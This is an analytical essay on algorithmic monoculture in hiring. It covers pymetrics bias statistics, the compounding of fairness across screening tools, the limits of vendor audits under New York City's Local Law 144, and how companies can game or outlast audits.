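Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a person rejected by a shared hiring algorithm can still find a job elsewhere, contrary to the usual objection to monoculture. If there are 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people will end up without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Once the first employer hires its favourite candidate, the next employer's favourite is someone else, even if both use the same ranking.

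They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one after the other. With a shared algorithm there are six possible rankings, and candidate C is left without a job in two of them. With separate algorithms there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C is left without a job in 12, so the chance is one-third either way. If firms instead hired everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would leave fewer people out, but only because the firms would hire more people in total.

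Hedden and Raghavan admit one exception: employers that all pursue the same candidates may fail to fill some vacancies, which would leave more people unemployed.

Kim and colleagues simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs and found that a shared model may benefit applicants. When all firms used the same model, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted, because they tended to have several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Sending 30 instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired when all firms used one model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

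Creel, whose work is the main target of Hedden and Raghavan's argument, thinks that what happens at the screening stage matters in itself. They report that she argues in an unpublished manuscript that only people whose applications reach a human have had a chance at the job. Those whom a shared algorithm always screens out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening, so that a borderline applicant who fails at one firm may pass at the next. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Creel and her co-authors likewise argue that allocating scarce resources fairly with machine learning often requires randomness.

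Creel's concern does not depend on bias against groups. In the abstract for a 2025 talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, she asks whether it is unfair for a system's quirks to keep excluding a small number of people, and whether the answer depends on any correlation with bias.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that getting past the screen could sometimes help a person who isn't hired, for example by giving them interview practice, but they think the benefit is usually small.

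Much of this disagreement is about which outcome to count. Hedden and Raghavan are right that the number of vacancies limits how many people can be hired, so the pymetrics results do not show that shared screening raises unemployment. But those results concern recommendations, and pymetrics had no fixed number to give, so more varied models could have let more people reach a human reviewer. How much that would have helped depends on how many of them would then have been hired, which the records do not show.

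Raghavan has also argued that monoculture can lower the quality of the people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions collectively, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each employer alone. Hedden and Raghavan still give this argument some weight, though it does not address how many people are left out.

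Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out under separate algorithms without being at the bottom of any ranking. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second could still end up with nothing. Hedden and Raghavan offer this in reply to the argument that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group than 90 algorithms are, because all 90 would have to be biased against it. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. A shared algorithm is the greater risk if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and separate algorithms are the greater risk if none does.

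The weakness of this argument is that it counts a group as excluded only if none of its members gets a job, and adverse impact is much milder than that. A model that recommends 43% of Black applicants and 58% of White applicants does not exclude Black applicants as a group in Hedden and Raghavan's sense, but it can still keep many of them from getting jobs.

For bias of this ordinary kind, a shared vendor changes the risk but not the expected number of biased encounters. In the earlier example, one of ten vendors is biased. If employers divide their business equally among all ten, a tenth of the group's applications are certain to meet bias. If every employer instead buys from the same vendor, and each of the ten is equally likely to be chosen, there is a 90% chance that the group meets no bias and a 10% chance that it meets bias at every employer, in which case nobody in the group can escape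 it by applying elsewhere.

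## What meeting a biased model costs an applicant

Reach counts the people who meet a biased model, but not the recommendations or jobs that they lose as a result.

### Counting lost recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues estimate the loss with a figure they call the shortfall. This is the number of extra recommendations a group would have received at biased positions if the models there had selected it at the top group's rate:

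$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_{j} n_j\,(t_j - s_j)$$

The sum covers the positions biased against the group. At position $j$, $n_j$ is the number of applications from the group, $s_j$ is the group's selection rate and $t_j$ is the top group's. If a model recommends 43 of 100 Black applicants and 58% of White applicants, that position adds 100 × (0.58 − 0.43) = 15 to the sum.

The table gives the results for pymetrics. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, is the average gap in selection rates at biased positions, weighted by the group's applications.

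| Group | Applications to biased positions | Shortfall | Share of those applications | Share of all the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39,986 | 11,513 | 28.8% | 7.45% |
| Asian | 115,317 | 29,320 | 25.4% | 3.75% |
| Black women | 29,772 | 7,838 | 26.3% | 11.54% |
| Black men | 30,158 | 8,610 | 28.5% | 10.12% |
| Women | 4,825 | 1,218 | 25.2% | 0.14% |

Asian applicants lost half as much per application as Black applicants, but their total loss was larger because they sent about 782,000 applications to tested positions, five times as many.

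The last column is the application share, $q$, multiplied by the average gap. For Black applicants, that is 25.87% × 28.8% = 7.45%. The average gap is similar for every group in the table, so the differences in loss per application come almost entirely from differences in $q$.

A gap of 28.8 percentage points is far beyond what the four-fifths rule allows. The top group's rate can't exceed 100%, so the Black rate at these positions was on average at most 71% of the top group's rate. If the top group's rate was about 60%, the Black rate was about half as high.

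The shortfall counts the recommendations that Black applicants lost at biased positions, without subtracting any they gained at positions where they did better than everyone else. Comparing the pooled selection rates for Black and White applicants (52.5% and 58.3%) over the same applications would give a loss of only about 9,000 recommendations. Black applicants may have done well at some other positions, or applied more often to positions that recommended most people, and either would make this second figure smaller.

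Like $q$, the shortfall depends on how the groups are defined. Counted as two groups, Black women and Black men have a combined shortfall of 16,448, 43% more than the 11,513 for Black applicants as a single group. The calculation also assumes that equal selection rates are the right target. No one measured how capable the applicants were, so the calculation does not show that 11,513 capable applicants failed the screen.

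### Exposed applicants who lose nothing, and others who lose

In the example of 100 Black applicants, the model recommends 43 and rejects 57. If it recommended them at the top group's rate, it would still reject 42. So only 15 of the 100 lose a recommendation, and there is no way to tell which of the 57 rejected applicants they are.

At pymetrics, 36,921 Black applicants applied to a biased position. If each of the 11,513 extra recommendations had gone to a different person, 31% of those applicants would have gained one. A fairer model might also have chosen different people from those the biased model recommended, so more than 31% could have had a different result.

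People who never apply to a biased position can lose recommendations too. Suppose another model recommends 58% of White applicants and 47% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.81, so the model passes, and none of its applicants count toward reach or the shortfall. But if 1,000 Black people apply, they get 110 fewer recommendations than they would at the White rate. That is over seven times the loss at the biased position with 100 Black applicants.

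There is some evidence of such losses at pymetrics. The average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.839, apparently a simple average over the 772 tested positions. Without the 82 biased positions, whose ratios were all between 0 and 0.8, the average is between 0.84 and 0.94. Part of the remaining gap below 1 is chance, because each position's ratio compares a group with whichever group happened to do best there. Even White applicants averaged only 0.962.

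The résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues gives better evidence that much of the loss can fall outside the cases a test identifies. They estimate "lost contacts", the additional employer responses that applicants with distinctively Black names would have received if employers had treated them like applicants with White names. The 23 companies they confidently identified as discriminating accounted for nearly 40% of lost contacts, so more than 60% occurred at the other 85. With a 2.1-percentage-point gap in contact rates and about 41,500 applications under Black names, there were roughly 870 lost contacts in total, over 500 of them at those 85 companies.

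### When every tool passes

Small disparities can also add up across a job search. Suppose every model in a market recommends 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and decides independently of the others. Each model's impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, so the share of biased models, the application share and reach are all zero.

| Applications | White applicants with at least one recommendation | Black applicants with at least one | White applicants rejected everywhere | Black applicants rejected everywhere | Ratio of rejection rates |
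|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 75% | 66.4% | 25% | 33.6% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.4% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.10% | 0.43% | 4.4 |

After ten applications, nearly everyone in both groups has a recommendation, but Black applicants are 4.4 times as likely as White applicants to be rejected everywhere. Quoting either fact alone would be misleading. Out of 100,000 people in each group, 431 Black applicants and 98 White applicants have no recommendation.

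If all ten positions used the same model, and it gave each person the same result every time, 50% of White applicants and 58% of Black applicants would be rejected for all ten. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate would fall from 4.4 to 1.2, but the gap between them would grow from 333 to 8,000 per 100,000 applicants.

The near-equality at ten applications also assumes that one recommendation is enough to get a job offer. If each recommendation has a 5% chance of leading to an offer, an application succeeds 2.5% of the time for White applicants and 2.1% of the time for Black applicants. After ten applications, 22.4% of White applicants and 19.1% of Black applicants have had an offer, a ratio of 0.85. A Black applicant would need about 12 applications to have the same chance as a White applicant with ten.

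Disparities grow faster when one employer uses several tools in series and an applicant must pass all of them. If each of three stages passes 50% of the White applicants and 42% of the Black applicants who reach it, 12.5% of White applicants and 7.4% of Black applicants pass all three. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is 0.84 at each stage and 0.84³ = 0.59 overall. It is already below 0.8 after two stages.

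This calculation requires the ratio to be 0.84 at each stage among the remaining applicants. If all three tools measured the same trait with the same cutoff, the later ones would reject nobody new and the overall ratio would stay at 0.84. A harsh first stage could also leave a stronger group of Black applicants, who would then do better at the next stage.

A real job search involves several employers that each use several stages. After ten applications to jobs with three stages, 74% of White applicants and 54% of Black applicants would have passed every stage for at least one job. With only one stage per job, the figures would have been 99.9% and 99.6%.

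### Why fair tools can be unfair together

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved a general version of this result. They start from individual fairness, which requires a classifier (a rule that accepts or rejects people) to treat similar people similarly. Let $D(u,v)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how different two people, $u$ and $v$, are for the task. If the classifier accepts them with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$, it is fair when:

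$$|p_u - p_v| \leq D(u,v)$$

For someone who needs only one acceptance, the relevant result is the "OR" of all the decisions: yes from the first employer, or the second, or any other. If classifier $i$ accepts person $u$ with probability $p_{i,u}$ and the classifiers decide independently, the chance of at least one acceptance is:

$$x_u = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_{i,u})$$

A set of classifiers has OR fairness if $|x_u - x_v| \leq D(u,v)$ for every pair of people. Dwork and Ilvento list access to employment as one setting that suits this definition, although they note that a second job offer can help an applicant negotiate salary.

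Their theorem covers any task in which at least two people are neither equivalent nor maximally different. For every such task, there is a set of individually fair classifiers that lacks OR fairness, even if all of them judge everyone. The proof takes two copies of one classifier and a pair of people whose acceptance rates differ by as much as fairness allows, so $p_u - p_v = D(u,v)$. The gap in their chances of at least one acceptance is then:

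$$x_u - x_v = (1-p_v)^2 - (1-p_u)^2 = D(u,v)\,\left[2-(p_u+p_v)\right]$$

If $p_u + p_v$ is less than 1, the bracket is more than 1 and the gap exceeds $D(u,v)$. We can always build a fair classifier with rates this low, which completes the proof.

Suppose two employers use the same kind of test, and each has a 50% chance of accepting one applicant and a 1% chance of accepting another. If the difference in the applicants' qualifications justifies a gap of 49 points, each employer is fair. But the applicants' chances of getting at least one acceptance are 75% and about 2%, a gap of 73 points. The gap eventually closes as they apply to more employers. For applicants with acceptance rates of 50% and 10%, it stays above the original 40 points until the ninth application.

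The theorem matters most where acceptance is rare. At the biased position, the rates of 58% and 43% add up to slightly more than 100%, so a second application to a similar position would slightly narrow the gap, from 15 points to 14.85. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that a set of classifiers with OR fairness keeps it when another fair classifier is added, provided that everyone already has at least a 50% chance of at least one acceptance and the new classifier accepts each person at least half the time. Many screening tools have pass rates near 50%, but the chance of getting a job from one application is usually far lower.

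#### Different numbers of applications

Unfairness is easier to produce when people face different numbers of classifiers. Two equally qualified applicants have $D(u,v) = 0$, so OR fairness requires them to have the same chance of at least one acceptance. If one applies once and the other twice, and each application succeeds with probability $p$, their chances differ by:

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p)$$

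The two applicants' chances differ unless $p$ is 0 or 1. At $p$ = 50%, one has a 50% chance and the other 75%, even though every employer treated them identically.

The ability to apply widely can depend on money. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, cite figures showing that US students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Most job applications have no fee, but they take time, and a person with a full-time job or children has less of it.

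#### Equal group rates can also diverge

Two groups can have the same average selection rate even if members of one are more likely to be rejected everywhere. Suppose a model accepts each member of one group with a probability of 75%. In another group, it always accepts half the members and accepts each of the others with a probability of 50%. Both groups have a selection rate of 75%, so the impact ratio is 1. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have at least one acceptance, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected both times.

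Dwork and Ilvento regard this example as partly a technicality, because the individuals' chances have moved closer together. The largest gap between two people falls from 50 points to 25 after two applications. Whether the market has become less fair depends on whether we compare groups or individuals.

Their results show what can happen but do not estimate how often it does. They also apply only if acceptance involves some chance. A pymetrics model always gives the same features the same score, so the chance would have to come from something else, such as how well an applicant plays the games that day or which models the employers use.

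### From recommendation to job

No one knows how many jobs the 11,513 missing recommendations would have led to, because the pymetrics records do not include interviews or hires. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the whole hiring pipeline of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, but it also had no data from employers on what happened after the agency sent them a shortlist.

The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications and would have produced about 1,400 recommendations. If the employer hired ten of the recommended applicants, one recommendation in 140 would have led to a job. At that rate, 11,513 extra recommendations would have meant about 80 more jobs for Black applicants, or about 820 with 100 hires per position. These figures are hypothetical and assume that recruiters choose among recommended applicants without regard to race.

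Recruiters could reduce the disparity or increase it. To cancel the gap for the position with rates of 58% and 43%, they would have to advance recommended Black applicants 1.35 times as often as recommended White applicants. The evidence on what recruiters do is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database, automated matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of a large company in which human judgments guided by algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgments alone. Neither finding shows what recruiters did with pymetrics scores, and recruiters who never look at rejected applicants cannot reverse a model's rejection.

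#### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan defend shared algorithms with an argument from Peng and Garg that assumes a fixed number of jobs. In Peng and Garg's model, there are fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm estimates every applicant's value with some error and makes offers to those whose estimates are above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff adjusts until every job is filled. In their simulation, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms, so 500 people go without a job whether the firms share one estimate or each make their own.

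Who those 500 are depends on whether the firms share an estimate. When the firms make independent estimates, the applicants with the highest true value get nearly all the jobs, because a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. When they share one estimate, a single error can lead every firm to reject a strong applicant.

The argument is right about the total, but one group can still lose jobs to another. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants compete for 100 jobs, and employers choose at random among the 58 White and 43 Black applicants whom a model recommends. About 57 White and 43 Black applicants get jobs, instead of 50 from each group. Either way, 100 applicants are left without a job, but about seven jobs have gone to White applicants instead of Black applicants. This loss is smaller than the shortfall of 15 recommendations because only the number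 of jobs is fixed.

Peng and Garg state that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias that a shared algorithm might spread. They also assume that firms always prefer to fill a place. If an employer instead leaves a vacancy open when too few applicants pass its screen, biased screening could reduce how many people are hired as well as change who is hired.

#### Delay and repeated rejection

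A person who eventually finds a job may still search longer because of the disparity. At success rates of 2.5% and 2.1% per application, the average search takes 40 applications for a White applicant and about 48 for a Black applicant. Unemployed people in the 2018 US survey applied for about seven jobs a month, so the roughly eight extra applications would take about a month. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment can use up savings, harm health and reduce the chance of later interviews, so early rejections can make later ones more likely.

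The harm is also greater if the same people are rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes this more likely, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They show that separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B gets no job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again.

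Their argument is convincing for algorithms that update their assessment of an applicant, but it applies less well to pymetrics. The vendor reused game results, so an applicant who gained a qualification a few months after playing would still have got the same score from the same model.

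## What an audit of a single vendor can show

Outside researchers could study pymetrics so closely only because the company volunteered its records. Other hiring tools, if they are checked for bias at all, usually get a vendor audit, which tests one company's tools in isolation. Such an audit can pass a company whose models disadvantage a group at many positions.

### How a vendor audit works

An auditor makes five choices, and each can change the result.

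1. Which models to test. A vendor with 500 models could have the auditor test all of them, a sample, one, or only the process that produces them.
2. Which data to use. Records of real applicants show what the tool did in practice, but many applicants never state their race. Test data, such as profiles of volunteers, can fill that gap but may not resemble the people who apply.
3. Which groups to compare. Testing race and sex separately can miss bias against Black women, as it did at pymetrics.
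4. Which statistic to calculate. If a tool sorts people into "recommend" and "do not recommend", the auditor can compare selection rates directly. If it gives a score, the auditor has to pick a cutoff.
5. What to publish. This can be a full table of rates, a pass or fail, or nothing.

The main strength of a vendor audit is that the vendor can act on the findings. If the model for a bank's analyst jobs has an impact ratio of 0.7, the vendor can retrain that model, and the repair will apply to every position that uses it. Someone who knows only that 30% of applicants met a biased model somewhere cannot tell which model to repair. A vendor audit can also take place before the tool screens any applicants, and an auditor who can read the code may find the cause of a disparity.

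### How pooling hides bias

An auditor with records from many positions can test each position separately or pool all the records. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job, and each job gets 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
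| Warehouse | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

The finance job shows statistically significant adverse impact against Black applicants, and the warehouse job shows the same against White applicants. Pooling the two jobs gives perfect equality, but Black applicants for the finance job still face adverse impact.

In 2023 Sara Kassir and colleagues at pymetrics published pooled selection rates for many groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reached the same result when they pooled their own records, with impact ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. The average ratio for Black applicants across positions was lower, at 0.839, but it also passes the four-fifths rule. They found the 82 positions that were biased against Black applicants only when they tested each position separately.

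Pooling positions by occupation hid nearly as much disparity. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a combined ratio below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and it had at most ten tested positions for either race.

Pooling can hide bias even when it all runs in the same direction. At the biased pymetrics positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was on average 28.8 percentage points below the top group's. If Black applicants had been selected at the same rate as White applicants everywhere else, and both groups had applied to the same mix of positions, the pooled ratio would have stayed at or above 0.8 unless more than about 40% of Black applicants' applications had gone to biased positions. The actual share was 26%.

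Pooling applicants across jobs can also suggest bias where there is none. For example, one job might accept 80% of applicants from each group and another 20%. If 80 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants choose the easier job, and the rest choose the harder one, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is then 0.47, although each job accepts both groups at the same rate.

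Pooling positions still makes sense because some have too few applicants for a test to detect a real gap. An auditor could publish the pooled result and the results by position, along with the number of positions too small to test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact by position. Sarah Bana told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit's finding at face value.

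### What auditors checked at pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University audited the software that pymetrics used to build its models. Pymetrics funded the work through a grant, paid in full beforehand, and the researchers kept the right to publish whatever they found, apart from proprietary material. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, report five checks:

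- They read the code to see whether it applied the four-fifths rule correctly to five racial groups and two genders, and found that it did.
- They looked for demographic information in the training process. The software used it only to test models after training.
- They tried to trick the system into approving a biased model by feeding it maliciously designed data. Every attempt failed.
- They looked for protection against human error, and found that two data scientists had to complete a checklist before releasing a model.
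- They examined how the software filled in missing game results. The method affected groups differently, but not enough to matter for the bias test.

Pymetrics passed an audit of the process that produces its models. Auditing the process gives some assurance about every model it produces, rather than only the few that would be tested individually. But that assurance covers only what the vendor's own test checks for.

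*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), written jointly with pymetrics staff, describes that test. The vendor ran each new model on a set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group. To pass, a model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 with the cutoff at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th. With about 2,000 people in each racial group, a model with a true ratio of 0.75 would rarely pass by chance.

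But these players were not the people who later applied for the job, so a model could pass the test and still show a disparity once in use. Pymetrics said it also tested models on real applicants after release, but the auditors did not examine that stage. Bommasani and colleagues later found the disparities in real applicants' results.

### How many models an auditor needs to test

The Northeastern audit inspected seven models, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Suppose an auditor draws seven models at random from a population in which 10.6% are biased, the share of tested pymetrics positions that were biased against Black applicants. The chance that none of the seven is biased is:

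$$(1-0.106)^7 = 0.46$$

Nearly half of such audits would therefore find no biased models, even with a perfect test. The auditor would need to test about 27 models to have a 95% chance of including at least one biased model.

| Share of models biased | Chance that seven include a biased one | Models needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 299 |
| 5% | 30% | 59 |
| 10.6% | 54% | 27 |
| 20% | 79% | 14 |

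If the test detects only half of the biased models it examines, the number of models an auditor needs to examine rises from 27 to about 55. Measuring a share of about 10.6% to within five percentage points would take roughly 146 models. Finding no bias in seven randomly chosen models would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share as high as 35%.

The Northeastern team used the seven pymetrics models to check that the training process applied its constraint, not to estimate how many models were biased in use. The seven were not a random sample, and the 10.6% counts positions rather than models, so the 46% is not the probability that the team missed a biased model. It does show that a clean result from a few models would prove little about hundreds of others.

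### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires audits of this kind. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

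The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although that ratio may be useful evidence in an applicant's discrimination claim. An employer that publishes nothing can be penalized up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost up to about $547,000.

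#### Pooled data from several employers

The city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the rules' example, a vendor gives an auditor records from multiple employers. The tool in the example selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants was 0.84 times the rate for White applicants.

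That table would look the same if half the Black applicants had applied to an employer that selected 20% of them and the other half to an employer that selected 67%. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

Cen and Alur also note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should test the hiring tool alone, the whole decision process around it, or part of that process.

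#### A cutoff that employers may not use

For tools that score applicants, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers with thousands of applicants would advance half of them, and a stricter cutoff can produce a much worse ratio between the groups' shares.

Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.82. If the employer advances only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio is about 0.64.

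### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, rather than sex alone. The rules' worked example contains 23 ratios, some for groups of fewer than 20 people. An audit can therefore easily include a low ratio by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that 53% of tools are biased.

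The earlier *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) counts ratios instead of audits, which makes the same kind of audit look much better. It covers 13 audit reports containing 386 ratios, an average of about 30 per report, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being 0.8 or lower, about 71% of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one that low.

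Some audits used data with no clear connection to the tool's real effects. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which the rules permit when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. In another set of test data, every group had the same selection rate.

Pooling made the other reports hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Employers can share an audit, so this may have been legal, but counting those reports separately would count the same evidence several times.

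#### Applicants of unknown race

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If $a$ members of a group applied, the tool selected $s$ of them, and $x$ further applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between:

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

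The lower limit assumes that all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The city's worked example has 250 such applicants. Applying the formula to Black applicants in that example gives a selection rate between 27% and 66%, which is 0.51 to 1.27 times the White rate.

Across the audits that reported enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is very unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

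### Enforcement in New York

The absence of a published audit could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that the law does not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers make that judgment themselves, and outsiders can rarely check it.

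The city has not investigated this very actively. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

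Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to check more carefully whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Applicants seldom know which tool screened them, so a system that waits for complaints will probably miss most violations. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

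Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditing experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

The audit seems unlikely to change much soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring-tool rules, but none to those rules. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but the study does not change what auditors must measure.

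### What other laws test

Most other laws on hiring tools do not require anyone to publish impact ratios. They also differ in whether they focus on a position, an employer or a vendor.

US federal law comes closest to testing individual positions for bias, because Title VII lets an applicant challenge the selection rates for a particular job at a particular employer. The government has become less willing to bring such cases itself. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Applicants can still sue, because neither the order nor the planned withdrawal of the federal guidelines repeals Title VII, but they have to obtain the position's data.

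The EU's AI Act regulates the system and places duties on both the vendor that provides it and the employer that uses it. It classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk by default, so the system must undergo a conformity assessment and be monitored after release. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for each position. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so employers would need to check whether the earlier date still applies.

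State laws mainly concern the employer:

- Illinois has required employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and prohibits its discriminatory use, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. Notice does not test a position, an employer or a vendor.
- California's civil rights regulator has applied the state's discrimination rules to automated hiring systems since October 2025. An employer does not have to commission an audit, but evidence of bias testing can matter if someone sues.
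- Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would make employers assess the impact of each high-risk system they use. Legislators later postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and its requirements may have changed again since then.

In Mobley v. Workday, the most important case for vendors, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. Vendors have usually been able to argue that the employer makes the hiring decision. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. HRD reported in 2026 that the judge was also considering whether the company could be liable under California law.

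That question concerns the vendor's responsibility, and a court that lets a case proceed has not found that the software discriminated. If vendors do become liable, they will have a strong reason to test their tools for every position, because a good average across all positions would be little protection against a claim about one job.

### When an audit expires

New York's law treats an audit as current for a year, but the audited tool can change much sooner. This is a particular problem for vendors that build on another company's language model, because that company can alter or withdraw the model at any time.

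In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) simulated an investment fund in which language models decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The test ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

The first round covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four-fifths of its original size.

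The direction of this bias was much more stable than its size. In every round, every model, including those that had replaced retired ones, gave more money to founders from elite universities. An old audit might therefore still be a useful warning about a type of model after its exact figures are out of date.

Facchini's test did not involve hiring, and the elite-university result concerns education, not race. But changes of this size could easily alter the outcome of a hiring audit. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.78 is 0.22 short of equality. Shrinking that gap by a fifth would raise the ratio to 0.82, and the tool would pass. A similar change in the other direction could make a passing tool fail while the employer's website still displayed the old result.

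Employers may get little warning before a model changes. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had given less notice than it promised. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed date.

Pymetrics trained its own models, so no outside provider could change them without its knowledge. But its audits could still go out of date if an employer began to attract different applicants.

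### How a company can game an audit

A vendor could also deliberately change a tool after passing an audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) analyses a company that shows an auditor one model and then uses another. The new model must give the same answer for every applicant whose result the auditor checked, but it can treat everyone else differently.

Suppose 500 White and 500 Black people apply, and the audited model accepts half of each group. The auditor checks 200 decisions, chosen to restrict the company as much as possible: 100 rejections of White applicants and 100 acceptances of Black applicants. The company keeps those 200 decisions, then accepts the other 150 White applicants it had rejected and rejects the other 150 Black applicants it had accepted. It now accepts 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and its decisions still match all 200 of the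 auditor's results.

If the auditor had checked 400 decisions in the same way, the company could have reached only 60% and 40%, which is still a ratio of 0.67. Verma and colleagues conclude that larger audits reduce the room for manipulation but do not eliminate it.

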